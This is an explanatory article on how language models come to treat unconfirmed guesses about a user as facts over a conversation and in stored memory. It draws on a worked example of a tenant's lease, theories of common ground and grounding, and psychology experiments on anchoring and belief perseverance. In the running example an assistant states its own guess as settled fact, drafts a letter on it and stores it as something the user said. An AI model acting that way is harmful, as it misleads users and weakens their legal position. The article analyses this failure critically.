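# How language models come to treat unconfirmed guesses about a user as facts in long conversations

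## What an unconfirmed inference is and how it gets carried forward

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to answer a person who has left something out. The model fills the gap with a guess about what the person wants or about their situation. Sometimes the person never confirms the guess, but the model still relies on it in later answers as if the person had said it. If the chatbot keeps notes about its users, the guess can also carry over into later conversations.

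Suppose a tenant in California has seven months left on a one-year lease. They tell an assistant that their landlord wants them out by the end of the month and ask what to do, but they don't mention what sort of lease they have. The assistant replies with six paragraphs on tenants' rights, and in the fourth it says the tenancy is probably month-to-month. The tenant skims this and asks about getting the deposit back. The assistant begins its next answer with "since you are on a month-to-month lease" and then explains deposits. A few messages later the tenant wants a letter to the landlord, and the assistant drafts one that asks for the proper notice period and offers to leave when it ends. Afterwards the system stores a note that the user rents month-to-month.

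The guess had some basis. The California Department of Real Estate's *Before You Agree to Rent* says the law presumes that a tenancy with monthly rent and no specified term runs month to month. But a tenant who doesn't mention a term may still have a lease that specifies one. A landlord can end a month-to-month tenancy with 30, 60 or sometimes 90 days' written notice, according to the department's chapter *Terminations and Evictions*, unless state or local law requires a good cause. During a fixed term, the landlord can't end the tenancy unless the tenant breaches the agreement, so by assuming a month-to-month tenancy, the letter gives up the tenant's best argument.

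The stored note could also do harm in the opposite direction. If the tenant opens a new chat two months later about a job in another city, the assistant might rely on the note and advise them to give notice and leave. A tenant who leaves a fixed-term lease early may owe rent for the rest of the term, or until the landlord finds a new tenant.

### From a guess to a stored fact

The supposition about the lease is an *unconfirmed inference*, which is something a model concludes about the user or the task that the user has neither stated nor accepted. An inference can be correct and still be unconfirmed, as this one would have been if the tenant had been renting month to month. A *premise* is any statement that a later answer relies on, whoever supplied it. By the time of the letter, the assistant's own supposition was a premise, just like the landlord's demand, which the tenant had reported.

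It took four steps to get there, beginning with the guess itself. The tenant's opening message was an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out information needed to determine what a good answer would be. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls a developer's prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, leaving "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors" possible. Advice for a month-to-month tenant and advice for a fixed-term tenant are both valid answers to the opening message, but they conflict.

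Next, the assistant failed to mark or check the guess properly. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), a paper on code written by language models, gives two simple ways to handle an ambiguous request: ask the user, or state the assumption so that the user can correct it. The assistant in the example only partly did the second, writing "probably" once, where the tenant was unlikely to notice it. Code is often worse, because the assumption may not appear in words at all. Across 180 pieces of generated code, *AssumptionMiner* reports an average of 3.8 assumptions per task that were not stated in the prompt and were found only on inspection. Every task had at least two.

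The model then relied on its guess. The phrase "Since you are on a month-to-month lease" takes the lease for granted and moves on to something else, which makes it easy for the reader to let it pass (theorists of conversation call this silent acceptance accommodation). The answer about the deposit would have been much the same for either kind of lease, so nothing in it revealed the error, but the letter depended entirely on the guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated conversations, where models often made assumptions in early turns, offered complete solutions too soon, and then relied too heavily on those solutions as more information arrived.

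Finally, the system stored the guess without recording that it was uncertain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, looked for this in two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, using constructed conversations in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement and the user moved on without accepting it. Of the ignored proposals that reached memory, 86% to 100% were stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user, depending on the agent and the underlying model. A proposal to turn down all future sales pitches isn't quite the same as a guess about a lease, but in both cases the record omitted that the user had never agreed.

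These steps don't always occur together. An assistant can guess and clearly say that it is guessing, or rely on a guess for one answer without storing it. Asking about the lease at any point before writing the letter would have prevented the error, as would leaving a blank in the letter for the type of tenancy.

### What the model reads at each turn

The assistant receives the conversation so far as input on every turn, rather than building up an impression of the tenant as a listener would. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversational history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement, in which the developer appends the model's previous output to the next input. Both companies can also keep the transcript on their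 own servers, which saves the developer some work, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input on every turn.

So when the tenant asks about the deposit, the model receives the assistant's first reply as input, including the word "probably." When the tenant asks for the letter, the model receives both that reply and the second one, which says "since you are on a month-to-month lease."

Each message in the transcript has a role label, usually "user" or "assistant", followed by the text. The format doesn't record whether the user accepted a statement or what the statement was based on. The label doesn't reliably identify the author either. Anthropic points out that earlier assistant turns may not have come from Claude, because developers may write synthetic ones and insert them.

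A careful reader of the tenant's transcript could still work out that the lease type was an unconfirmed guess, because the assistant brings it up and the tenant never mentions or responds to it. But the model has to infer this from what the tenant didn't say, while the claim itself appears explicitly in the text twice.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a model's earlier reply caused an error in a later one. A user asked for code that clustered data with a method called UMAP, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its previous reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, the Jaccard distance metric, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed that reply, the model wrote correct code. They use the term *context pollution* for the spread of errors or invented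 details from a model's earlier replies into its later ones.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, offer a formal way to describe the damage. They separate the history of a conversation, which is what the parties said, from the assistant's *working state*, which is how it interpreted what they said. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of things the user might want. Each interpretation acts as a filter $\tilde{\ell}_j$ that gives 1 to every candidate it allows and 0 to every candidate it rules out. After $i$ turns the candidates left are

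$$\mathcal{X}_i = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : \tilde{\ell}_j(x) = 1 \text{ for all } j \le i\}.$$

In one example, a traveller says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant mistakenly records a departure before six. This removes the right flight from $\mathcal{X}_i$, the set of flights still under consideration. Later details about price or airline only narrow the set further, so every flight the assistant proposes will be wrong. When the traveller rejects one, the rejection shows that something went wrong, but not which interpretation caused it.

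The traveller's assistant misread something the user said, whereas the tenant's assistant added something the user hadn't said. The addition still shrinks the set in the same way, by removing every fixed-term lease. Treating each reading as a strict filter probably overstates the problem for a real language model, which can notice a contradiction and revise an earlier reading. Experiments are needed to find out how often models do that.

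### Summaries and stored notes

Each model has a *context window*, a limit on the combined length of a request's input and output. One way to keep a long conversation under this limit is to replace older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes having the model write this summary itself, and suggests that developers write their own instructions for it when the default summary drops something a later turn needs.

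A summary of a conversation can easily leave out a "probably". If it reads "tenant on a month-to-month lease" and replaces the original exchange, the model can no longer tell that this was a guess. People cannot always check the summary either. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the compressed record that its system passes forward as opaque and not meant for humans to interpret.

Summaries stay within one conversation. *Persistent memory* is a set of notes about a user that a system stores and feeds back to the model in later conversations. ChatGPT's first such feature, in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a July trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes its replacement, a background process that draws on many past chats and needs no request to remember anything. A lease type could therefore become a note about the tenant without anyone deciding that it should.

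Users can review and correct some of what ChatGPT stores. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary they see doesn't necessarily include every detail that memory can draw on, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The wrong lease could therefore remain in memory even after the tenant deletes the whole landlord conversation.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a memory, which is information the system extracts from the user's input and keeps, from an inference, which is a conclusion the input doesn't state. Someone who wants help with an email requesting sick leave hasn't described their health, their job or their relationship with their manager, but a model could plausibly infer something about all three. The note about the lease is an inference stored as if the user had stated it.

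### What the problem is not

An assistant that wrongly assumes a tenant has a month-to-month lease makes a different kind of error from one that cites a nonexistent California statute, though people often describe both as making things up. Anyone with access to the statutes can catch the false citation. But month-to-month leases do exist, so checking the law wouldn't reveal the mistake about the lease, which only the tenant or the landlord could recognize.

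Agreeing with a user's false claim is a different problem, because the falsehood starts with the user rather than the assistant. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses *SYCON*, a test that gives a model questions containing a false assumption and scores whether the reply challenges the assumption or treats it as true. The two problems can overlap. If the tenant picks up the assistant's phrase and writes "as I'm month-to-month, should I start packing?", that message contains a false claim that the assistant introduced, though anyone who read only that message would blame the tenant.

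The assistant hasn't forgotten anything either. A longer or better memory might have helped if the tenant had said at the start that they'd signed until next summer and the assistant had lost track of this by the ninth message. But the tenant hadn't said so, and a better memory would only preserve the guess more faithfully. Even when Chen and colleagues gave agents the complete history, 71% of the agents' errors occurred with the relevant evidence available to them.

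### Why models should guess anyway

An assistant that assumed nothing would be close to useless. It would have to ask the tenant about the lease, the city, the rent, the age of the building and the landlord's reasons before giving any advice. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) argue in *Implicit Intelligence* that people leave things unsaid because they expect a listener to fill them in. Models also fail by inferring too little. The best of the 16 models tested in the paper passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios in which a good result depended on requirements the user hadn't stated, such as privacy or accessibility.

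Models' guesses are also often right. When Yang and colleagues left requirements out of prompts, the models still met them with over 98% accuracy in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under particular conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The study tested developers' requirements on models that are now old, and guesses about a user's lease type may behave differently. But the pattern makes sense, because a guess about what nearly everyone wants is safer than a guess about what is true of one person. Stating every requirement can also cause problems, since performance could fall by 19% as more were added to the prompt.

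It was reasonable for the tenant's assistant to guess. It could have given advice for a month-to-month lease, said that a fixed term would change the advice, and kept both possibilities open until the tenant answered. But by the time of the letter, it no longer distinguished what the tenant had said from what it had assumed. To prevent this, some proposed remedies keep a running record of who supplied each premise.

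### The kinds of evidence

No single type of study covers all four steps. Theories of conversation explain why people can take silence as agreement, and how a statement enters the common ground, which is what the participants assume they all accept. Psychologists have run experiments on people who stick to a first estimate or remember their own inferences as things they heard. Those results suggest what to look for in models, though a model may make the same mistake for different reasons.

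Studies of the models themselves trade control against realism. In a simulated conversation, researchers know exactly what the user has revealed and when, so they can tell an assumption from a fact. But the user is artificial, and Laban and colleagues caution that their conversations don't represent how people talk to chatbots. Narrower tests check whether a model asks before it assumes, or gives up an early conclusion when new information counts against it. Chat logs record real users, but they seldom contain the facts needed to check a model's guesses about the user. Someone reading the tenant's conversation, for example, couldn't tell that the lease ran for a year.

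Researchers can test a memory system by comparing a stored note with the conversation it came from and checking whether the note left out any uncertainty. The best evidence about causes comes from experiments that change something, such as deleting the assistant's earlier replies or retraining the model, and then measure whether errors fall.

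## Theories of how a statement comes to count as agreed

The tenant never told the assistant that the lease was month-to-month, but never objected to the idea either. Between two people, not objecting is sometimes enough for a statement to count as agreed. The philosophers and psychologists who worked out when it is enough were mostly thinking of people, often people talking aloud. Some of their reasoning fails when one party is a chatbot that writes six paragraphs at a time.

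### Common ground and accommodation

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines a proposition as common ground if everyone in the group accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a proposition, which is weaker than believing it, means treating it as true for some reason and ignoring, at least for now, the possibility that it is false.

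The parties to a conversation can be wrong about what is common ground. Stalnaker calls a context "defective" when they presuppose different things, and says they may all fail to notice the difference. The tenant's conversation is defective by the second reply, because the assistant writes as though the lease type were settled when the tenant has not confirmed it.

People often add to the common ground without asserting anything. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because "I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob didn't know that she had a sister. Alice presupposes it, meaning that she takes it for granted while making a point about something else. Bob doesn't question it, and from then on he assumes that Alice has a sister. If he argues, it is about the meeting, for example by suggesting that the sister could take a bus.

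In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) uses the term *accommodation* for the way a missing presupposition comes into existence when someone says something that requires it, other things being equal and within limits. Lewis compares conversation to baseball, where a running score determines which moves are correct. But the score in a conversation usually changes to fit the move, whereas a batter who walks to first base after three balls has made a mistake, and the count stays at three.

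Lewis adds the condition that the listeners go along with the presupposition. Any of them could block it by objecting. Bob has good reason not to object because, as Stalnaker points out, he and Alice both assume that she knows whether she has a sister.

The assistant's "since you are on a month-to-month lease" has a similar structure, but here the listener knows the facts. People don't usually let a false statement about their own home stand, so the tenant's failure to object seems to be quite good evidence that the statement is true. But this holds only if the tenant read the phrase, understood it and would have thought a mistake worth correcting.

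Some tenants won't understand the term "month-to-month". Someone who pays rent every month could suppose that it describes the payments, and might hesitate to correct an assistant that seems to know housing law. Others will let an error pass because it doesn't matter yet. Stalnaker describes a party where Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. Bob may say nothing, since he can tell whom she means and a correction would only interrupt. It then becomes common ground that the man is drinking a martini, even though Bob doesn't believe it. If Alice started worrying about the man driving home, Bob would have to speak up. A tenant may likewise leave the wrong lease type uncorrected while the conversation is about the deposit.

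Listeners also consider who is speaking. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed 106 students slides of a car accident, then gave some of them questions that presupposed things the slides didn't show, such as bushes on a street corner. Two days later, the students were asked whether they had seen four such things. When the leading questions had no named source, students wrongly said yes to an average of 0.94 of the four things, compared with 0.43 after neutral questions. When the questionnaire named its author as the lawyer for the driver at fault, the average was 0.54. A chatbot has no obvious stake in anyone's lease, so readers probably treat its presuppositions more like those of the unnamed source. But the students saw the accident for less than half a minute, and it should be harder to mislead people about a contract they signed.

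### Grades of evidence

The psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, object that accounts like these skip a step. Saying a sentence isn't enough to put its content into the common ground, because the listener may have misheard it or been thinking about something else. Drawing on recordings of everyday British conversations, they divide each contribution into a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution succeeds when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. The process of reaching this shared belief is called *grounding*.

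Speakers could instead assume that all is well unless someone complains. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, reject this as a description of what people do, because anyone who looked only for signs of trouble would often accept information with little justification. People look for positive evidence too. Clark and Schaefer sort it into five grades, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

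| Evidence | What the listener does | What the tenant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps watching and listening, with no sign of a problem | Nothing that the assistant can observe |
| Relevant next contribution | Goes on to something that fits what the speaker said | Ask how much notice a month-to-month tenant gets |
| Acknowledgement | Nods or says "uh huh" | Type "ok" |
| Demonstration | Shows what they understood, for instance by paraphrasing | Ask "so the landlord can end it any month, with notice?" |
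| Display | Repeats the speaker's words | Type "month-to-month, right" |

Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, doubts this order. Repeating someone's words shows that you heard them, while paraphrasing them shows that you understood at least some of what they meant. For example, a tenant who misunderstands "month-to-month" in a lease can still repeat the term, but a paraphrase would probably expose the mistake.

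Clark and Schaefer's five kinds of evidence show that a listener has understood an utterance, which doesn't mean the listener agrees with it. When they write that a listener accepts an utterance, they mean the listener accepts it as understood. A tenant could know what a month-to-month lease is and have a different kind. An "ok" after six paragraphs could mean "I agree with all of that" or just "I've read it." To confirm the lease type, the tenant would have to say something about the lease itself, such as that they never signed for a fixed term.

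How much evidence people need before they treat a statement as agreed depends on what they are trying to do. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back word for word more than 70% of the time, presumably because one wrong digit makes the number useless. People who are gossiping don't need to be that careful. The standard can also rise during a conversation. The assistant needed better evidence about the lease to write the letter than to answer the question about the deposit.

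### What a user's silence proves

When people talk face to face, moving on is often fair evidence of acceptance, partly because each turn gives the listener little to accept. Clark and Schaefer report that in the British recordings, a new turn began after a median of 13 words. When someone spoke for 30 words or more, the listener put in a "yes" or an "m" after a median of nine words. People can therefore repair a misunderstanding before it grows. If the assistant's first reply ran to 400 words, it contained about thirty 13-word contributions, and the tenant answered all of them with one question.

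Even in speech, moving on doesn't always count as acceptance. In one of the recordings, a teacher mentions a boy from a particular school, a friend asks the boy's name, and the teacher carries on talking about other students. Clark and Schaefer treat the question as having failed, rather than as accepted, because what came next had nothing to do with it.

Traum goes further and asks how anyone can tell acceptance from "mere obliviousness" when the next remark would have been just as relevant without the earlier one. The tenant's question about the deposit, for example, is almost no evidence about the lease, because someone who had never seen the fourth paragraph could have asked it in the same words. A question about how much notice a month-to-month tenant gets would have been better evidence, since it makes little sense from someone who hadn't read that paragraph.

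Typing makes silence harder to interpret. The assistant can't see the tenant frown or stop reading, and an "ok" takes more effort to type than to say, so its absence means less. People who write to each other seem to allow for this. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan imagines Don emailing Michael about meeting at a restaurant. If no reply comes, Don may telephone rather than treat the plan as agreed. Text has the advantage of staying on the screen, so the tenant can go back and check the fourth paragraph, but they need some reason to do so.

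The second reply put the claim at the start, where the tenant probably saw it, but in a subordinate clause. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, tested whether people miss more errors in subordinate clauses than in main clauses. They played 64 recorded sentences to 32 undergraduates, who judged each one true or false. Some sentences contradicted something most students know, for example by saying that the liver is found only in humans. On average, the students missed 2.0 of 18 errors in main clauses (about 11%) and 3.4 of 18 in subordinate clauses (about 19%). A second experiment, with written paragraphs, found a difference in the same direction.

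Those students were looking for errors, and Baker and Wagner expected a bigger effect in ordinary reading. They cite an earlier study by Baker in which students read a passage with a sentence that began "As governor of Montana, Ronald Reagan". Most of the students knew that Reagan had governed California, but only 24% noticed a problem when Baker asked them to underline anything hard to understand. After a warning that some passages contradicted what they knew, 51% did. The tenant may notice a mistake about their own lease more easily than a mistake about Reagan, but nobody had warned them to look for one.

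Some philosophers would still let the assistant assume that a user who doesn't respond to a guess hasn't rejected it. As Klieber (2024) explains in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, Sanford Goldberg holds that speakers are by default entitled to expect this of listeners who stay silent. The entitlement lapses when, for example, objecting is difficult or the matter is too trivial to bother with. Klieber disputes the default itself because silence can also convey rejection. *Eloquent Silences* makes the stronger claim that when people use silence to communicate, it usually doesn't express acceptance.

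The tenant's case is different again, because the tenant said other things but didn't mention the lease type. Klieber distinguishes this from saying nothing, and doubts that a single principle could cover both. A tenant who skimmed past the lease type didn't mean to communicate anything by not mentioning it.

### The arithmetic of stacked guesses

A user's silence is stronger evidence for a guess when users are more likely to object to wrong guesses. Suppose a model guesses that a tenant's lease is month-to-month, the guess is 80% likely to be right, and tenants never object when it is right. If 90% of tenants on a fixed term would object, silence raises the probability to about 98%. If only 30% of them would, because the rest skim or don't think it matters, silence raises it to only about 85%.

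By the time an assistant drafts a letter, it may be relying on several guesses. The tenant's letter could depend on four: that the lease is month-to-month, that no law requires the landlord to have a good cause, that the tenant has paid the rent on time, and that the tenant is willing to leave. If each is 80% likely and they are independent, the probability that all four are right is

$$0.8^4 = 0.4096,$$

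or about 41%. The letter has a 59% chance of containing at least one false premise, although each guess looked fairly safe when the assistant made it.

Accepting something, in Stalnaker's sense, means ignoring the possibility that it is false, and people do this all the time without much trouble. But an assistant that accepts four independent guesses, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, ignores a 59% chance that at least one of them is wrong. If the transcript states all four guesses as plain facts, nothing in it shows this combined risk.

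The problem gets worse when the assistant derives one guess from another. Suppose the first guess is 80% likely to be right, and each later guess is 80% likely to be right if the one before it was and certainly wrong otherwise. Then the second guess is only 64% likely to be right, the third 51% and the fourth 41%. An assistant that had already recorded the first three as facts would still put the fourth at 80%.

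Real guesses are rarely independent, so the general formula uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(G_1, G_2, G_3, G_4) = P(G_1)\,P(G_2 \mid G_1)\,P(G_3 \mid G_1, G_2)\,P(G_4 \mid G_1, G_2, G_3).$$

Guesses often come from one overall picture of the user, such as someone renting informally from a small landlord, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If the first of four guesses is 80% likely to be right, and each later one is 95% likely given that the earlier ones were right, all four are right 69% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, the figure is 80%. Correlation can also lower the probability. If each guess is 80% likely but no two are ever wrong at once, all four are right only 20% of the time. So if all we know is that each guess is 80% likely, the probability that all four are right could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

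In all of those cases where each guess is 80% likely overall, the average number of wrong guesses is the same, 0.8 out of four. Positive correlation just bunches the errors, so the assistant is completely right more often but further off when it is wrong. It also makes a question more useful. Confirming one of four independent guesses raises the chance that all are right from 41% to 51%, whereas confirming one of four that stand or fall together settles them all. (Whether the answer is worth the user's time is a separate calculation.)

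An assistant could keep some of this uncertainty visible by grading its premises. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* ranks mutual beliefs by the source of their evidence, from weakest to strongest: hypothesis, default, inference, linguistic evidence and physical evidence. The lease type would start as a default or an inference, and the assistant shouldn't raise its rank just for having repeated it.

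These theories describe when people ought to treat something as agreed, but a language model may not behave that way. Lewis assumes that speakers keep the conversational score in some mental representation, but he does not say exactly what it is. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model has anything equivalent.

Engineers can't simply build the theory into a system either, because the system has to decide what to do next before it can tell where a contribution ends. Traum gives the example of someone who says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges." On Clark and Schaefer's account, this is one contribution if the listener says "ok" only at the end, but two if the listener also says "ok" in the middle. Nobody can tell which it will be from the first instruction alone. The tenant's assistant had only the transcript to go on when it wrote the letter. Only tests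 of models can show whether they give their own earlier "since you are" less weight than something the user said.

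## Experiments on people: anchoring, belief perseverance and mistaking inferences for memories

People also rely on unconfirmed guesses, and psychologists have found several reasons why. *Anchoring* is the pull of an initial value or answer on later judgements. *Belief perseverance* is keeping a belief after the evidence for it has been withdrawn or refuted. *Source monitoring* is identifying where information came from, and it fails when, for example, someone remembers hearing something they only inferred. Anchoring, belief perseverance or a failure of source monitoring could lead a human adviser to treat a guess about a tenant's lease as a fact, but they occur under different conditions, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

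### Anchoring

In an experiment published in 1974, psychologists asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Before giving an estimate, each person saw a wheel of fortune spun and said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. The participants had no reason to think the wheel was informative, so an anchor can affect people who don't believe it. Later attempts to repeat anchoring experiments, some with thousands of participants, have generally succeeded.

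People can also produce their own starting point, as the tenant's assistant did. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, but not nearly far enough. After three numbers, the first group would have reached 336 and the second only 6.

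Anchoring may also explain why people are too confident in plans that depend on several things going right. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing it each time, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that is half red. The seven draws are slightly less likely to succeed, at 48% compared with 50%. People seem to start from the 90% and not adjust down far enough. Someone writing a letter that relies on several fairly safe guesses about a tenant could be too confident in it for the same reason.

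People also give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate quantities. In most studies that asked for a range with a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value fell outside it about 30% of the time. This is probably because people start from their best estimate and don't move far enough from it in either direction.

These experiments are about quantities, so the results apply more directly to something like an assistant's early guess at a tenant's moving budget, which could pull every later figure towards it. They apply less directly to a guess about the lease type, because people don't adjust gradually from "month-to-month" towards "fixed term".

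### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with a total of 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them that they had done well or badly. This feedback was false and assigned at random, as the experimenters later explained to them. Even after the explanation, participants told they had done well rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had done badly. Observers who watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, also kept their first impressions.

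The experimenters had more success when they also described how first impressions can survive in this way. The participants then generally lost their false beliefs about themselves.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested whether explaining a belief makes it last longer. Sixty Stanford students read about one successful firefighter and one unsuccessful one, along with each man's answers to a test of how willing he was to take risks. The successful firefighter was the bolder of the two for half of the students and the more cautious for the rest. Some students then explained in writing the link between risk-taking and success. Afterwards, the experimenters told most of the students that both firefighters were fictitious.

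All the students then predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new test questions. Each score below is the percentage predicted for good firefighters minus the percentage for bad ones, averaged over ten students. A positive score means the students thought risk-takers did better.

| What happened before the predictions | Bold firefighter succeeded | Cautious firefighter succeeded | Gap |
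|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation written, cases not withdrawn | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| No explanation written, cases withdrawn | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Explanation written, cases withdrawn | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Withdrawing the cases left 45% of the gap among students who hadn't written an explanation and 84% among those who had. A fully effective withdrawal would have left almost none. On another of the study's three measures, explaining had an effect in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

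In interviews afterwards, all the students could accurately describe what the experimenters had told them about the cases, but they thought the link they had read about happened to be the true one. One student, who had read about a bold firefighter succeeding, warned the experimenters that they would never convince anybody of the opposite. A 2023 study, *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, produced the same effect with beliefs about firefighters and reports that other researchers had done so many times before.

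The content of an explanation may matter too. In an earlier experiment with 70 students, Anderson and colleagues found that some gave a general reason, such as that saving lives requires taking risks, while others only restated what the two firefighters had answered. Beliefs persisted more strongly among those who gave a general reason, presumably because the reason still seemed sound without the firefighters as evidence. The relationship was in the same direction in the second experiment, but it was weaker and not statistically significant.

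Keeping some of the belief isn't always a mistake, because a fictitious case can lead someone to think of a real reason or remember a real example, and neither depends on the case being true. But as the psychologists point out, students were assigned at random to read about different firefighters and came away with opposite beliefs, so they can't all have been right.

The letter is probably the closest thing to an explanation in the tenant's conversation. In it, the assistant worked out what followed from a month-to-month lease and wrote it up at length. A human adviser who had written such a letter might find the guess about the lease harder to drop than one who had only mentioned it in passing.

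### What a correction leaves behind

People can also accept a correction, remember it and still reason from the information it corrected. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. *Enhancing misinformation correction*, a 2024 study, distinguishes it from belief perseverance. The firefighter studies of belief perseverance measured what people believed about a general question, whereas studies of continued influence usually measure how people fill in the details of a particular event.

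In the first experiment in Johnson and Seifert's *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), 61 students read 13 short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire. One message said that a closet near the start of the fire contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and for some readers a later message said that the closet had been empty. The students then answered ten questions that required some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. Readers who got the correction gave an average of 3.40 answers that relied on the paint and gas, compared with 3.88 for readers who didn't get it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, yet 80% of the readers who got the correction remembered it.

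A third group read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this too, but they averaged just 1.13 such answers. So readers went on using the paint and gas when these had explained the fire, but having the idea in mind wasn't enough to produce the effect.

That suggests giving people another explanation as a remedy. In a second experiment, with 81 students, some readers learned that the closet had been empty and that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances. They averaged 2.60 answers based on the paint and gas, against 4.14 for readers who learned only that the closet was empty. Readers who had never heard of the paint and gas averaged 2.10. The alternative explanation helped even though fewer of those who received it remembered the correction (75%, against 95%). But they still mentioned the paint and gas directly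 about as often as the others who had read about them.

Correcting an error quickly doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from relying on it. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found that readers drew as many inferences from false information when it was corrected immediately as when it was corrected later. This counts against the idea that people simply fail to revise conclusions they reached before the correction, because readers who were corrected immediately had little time to reach any.

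The effect may be smaller than these experiments suggest. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated one of the 1994 experiments online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers. Those who had read the false information and its correction gave 21.7 of 60 points to answers based on it, compared with 15.8 for those who had never read it. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original 1.52, and with so few people the true figure could be much lower or higher. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning about the effect reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on outdated information. A general reminder that facts sometimes go unchecked helped less.

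If models behave similarly, the wording of a tenant's correction could matter. "I'm not month-to-month" only rejects the assistant's guess, while "I signed a lease until next June" also gives the assistant a fact to reason from instead.

### Inferences that people remember as statements

A guess can turn into a false memory even when nobody has corrected anything. In a 1973 experiment, people heard short stories, including one about a man fixing a birdhouse. Some heard that he was pounding a nail, and others that he was looking for one. No version mentioned a hammer, but those who had heard about the pounding were later more likely to say they recognised a sentence in which he used a hammer. They had sensibly inferred the hammer, then mistook their inference for part of the story.

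Other people can also supply the false detail, as Dodd and Bradshaw did with their leading questions. In a similar experiment described by Ayers and Reder (1998), people who had seen a stop sign were more likely to report a yield sign after a question that presupposed one. The tenant could make this kind of mistake after reading "since you are on a month-to-month lease". An adviser who misremembers a guess as something the tenant said is closer to the listeners in the birdhouse experiment, because the adviser supplied the detail.

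*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gives the standard account of such errors, and also covers eyewitness testimony and cases where people take fiction for fact. On this account, people usually judge where a memory came from by what it contains, such as how much they can picture or whether they recall working something out, rather than by looking up a stored label. They can therefore mistake a vivid inference for something they heard. In *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, Johnson and Kounios measured how quickly people make these judgements and found that accuracy rose faster for things they had imagined than for things they had perceived. This fits the idea that the two kinds of memory contain different mixtures of information.

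People can also remember an event without believing that it happened. *Debriefing works*, a 2023 study, followed up with people a week after telling them in detail that some news stories they had read were fake. Some still remembered the events in those stories but mostly no longer believed they had happened.

### How the effects differ

These effects can look the same from outside, since in each case someone relies on something they shouldn't. Knowing what had to happen beforehand helps to tell them apart.

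| Effect | What it requires | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An earlier value or answer | Believing that value or answer |
| Belief perseverance | A belief whose evidence someone has withdrawn or refuted | Forgetting that this happened |
| Source-monitoring error | A mistake about where information came from | Any resistance to correction |

The three experiments show different errors. Someone who wrongly remembers hearing about the hammer might give up that memory as soon as they see the story in writing. A student who still trusts the firefighters' lesson knows where it came from. A person who guesses 45% after the wheel stops at 65 need not have believed anything false about the wheel.

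The tenant's conversation is not an example of belief perseverance, because the tenant never challenged the guess. It would be one only if the tenant mentioned the one-year lease and the assistant kept writing about notice periods.

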